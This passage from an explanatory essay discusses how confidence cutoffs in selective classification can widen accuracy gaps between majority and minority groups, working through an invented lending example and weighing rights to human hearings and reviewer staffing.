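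This happens when a model learns a shortcut that works for most cases. In one of the data sets, most waterbirds appear against water, so the model learns to rely on the background. When shown a waterbird on land, it may be both wrong and confident. A confidence cutoff removes low-confidence answers but keeps these mistakes. Jones and colleagues show that, for many common distributions of confidence, a stricter cutoff raises accuracy in groups where it starts above 50% and lowers it in groups where it starts below 50%.

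An example with invented figures shows the effect on an approve-or-deny system with 900 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's accuracy if it decides every case | 92% | 45% |
| Share of cases that go to a person | 33% | 60% |
| Machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps | 98% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the whole system with perfect reviewers | 98.7% | 72% |

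Across both groups, the machine's accuracy on the cases it decides rises from 87% to 94%, so the firm's usual report would show an improvement. But the accuracy gap between the groups on those cases grows from 47 points to 68. If reviewers correct every mistake they see, the gap for the whole system narrows to about 27 points. Review still removes 83% of the errors for the majority but only 49% for the minority, and minority applicants wait for a reviewer nearly twice as often.

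Jones and colleagues' finding therefore applies most directly to the automatic decisions. Whether the complete system is less equal depends on the reviewers, who may share the model's bias. Green cites evidence that US judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Later work found the same problem in other settings and tried to reduce it. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2022) shows that when a system predicts a quantity rather than a category, its predictions can also get worse for a minority group as it answers fewer cases. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) trains models so that the same confidence implies the same accuracy in every group. Jones and colleagues saw more even gains across groups when they trained models from the start to do well on the worst-served group. Separate cutoffs for each group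 could help, but US law generally forbids lenders from using race or sex in credit decisions. A firm should at least use its random audits to measure errors by group.

### Decisions that may require a hearing

Some people object to pricing review at all. They argue that a person who may lose their liberty, benefits or custody of a child has a right to be heard by someone who can understand their circumstances and answer for the decision. In their view, the hearing has value even if it never changes the result, so a review should not be judged by its expected saving. Green cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, but also cites Aziz Huq, who doubts that a general right to a human decision is wise.

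The objection is convincing for decisions like these. A defendant keeps the right to a hearing even when a model predicts the verdict with 99% confidence. The objection is much weaker for a declined card payment, where the customer can use another card. It also gives little reason to review approvals, since people rarely need a hearing when they are getting what they asked for.

Where applicants have a right to a hearing, the law should make it a fixed requirement, and the cost comparison should apply only to the remaining choices. The cost of hearings still matters because somebody has to provide them. Suppose a proper hearing takes half an hour and costs the firm $25. If automatic denial is illegal and the firm must hear 1,000 cases a day, it needs about 78 reviewers. If it employs only 28, either each case gets less than 11 minutes or most applicants wait. A legal right to a hearing therefore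 requires enough staff and a minimum standard for what counts as a hearing.
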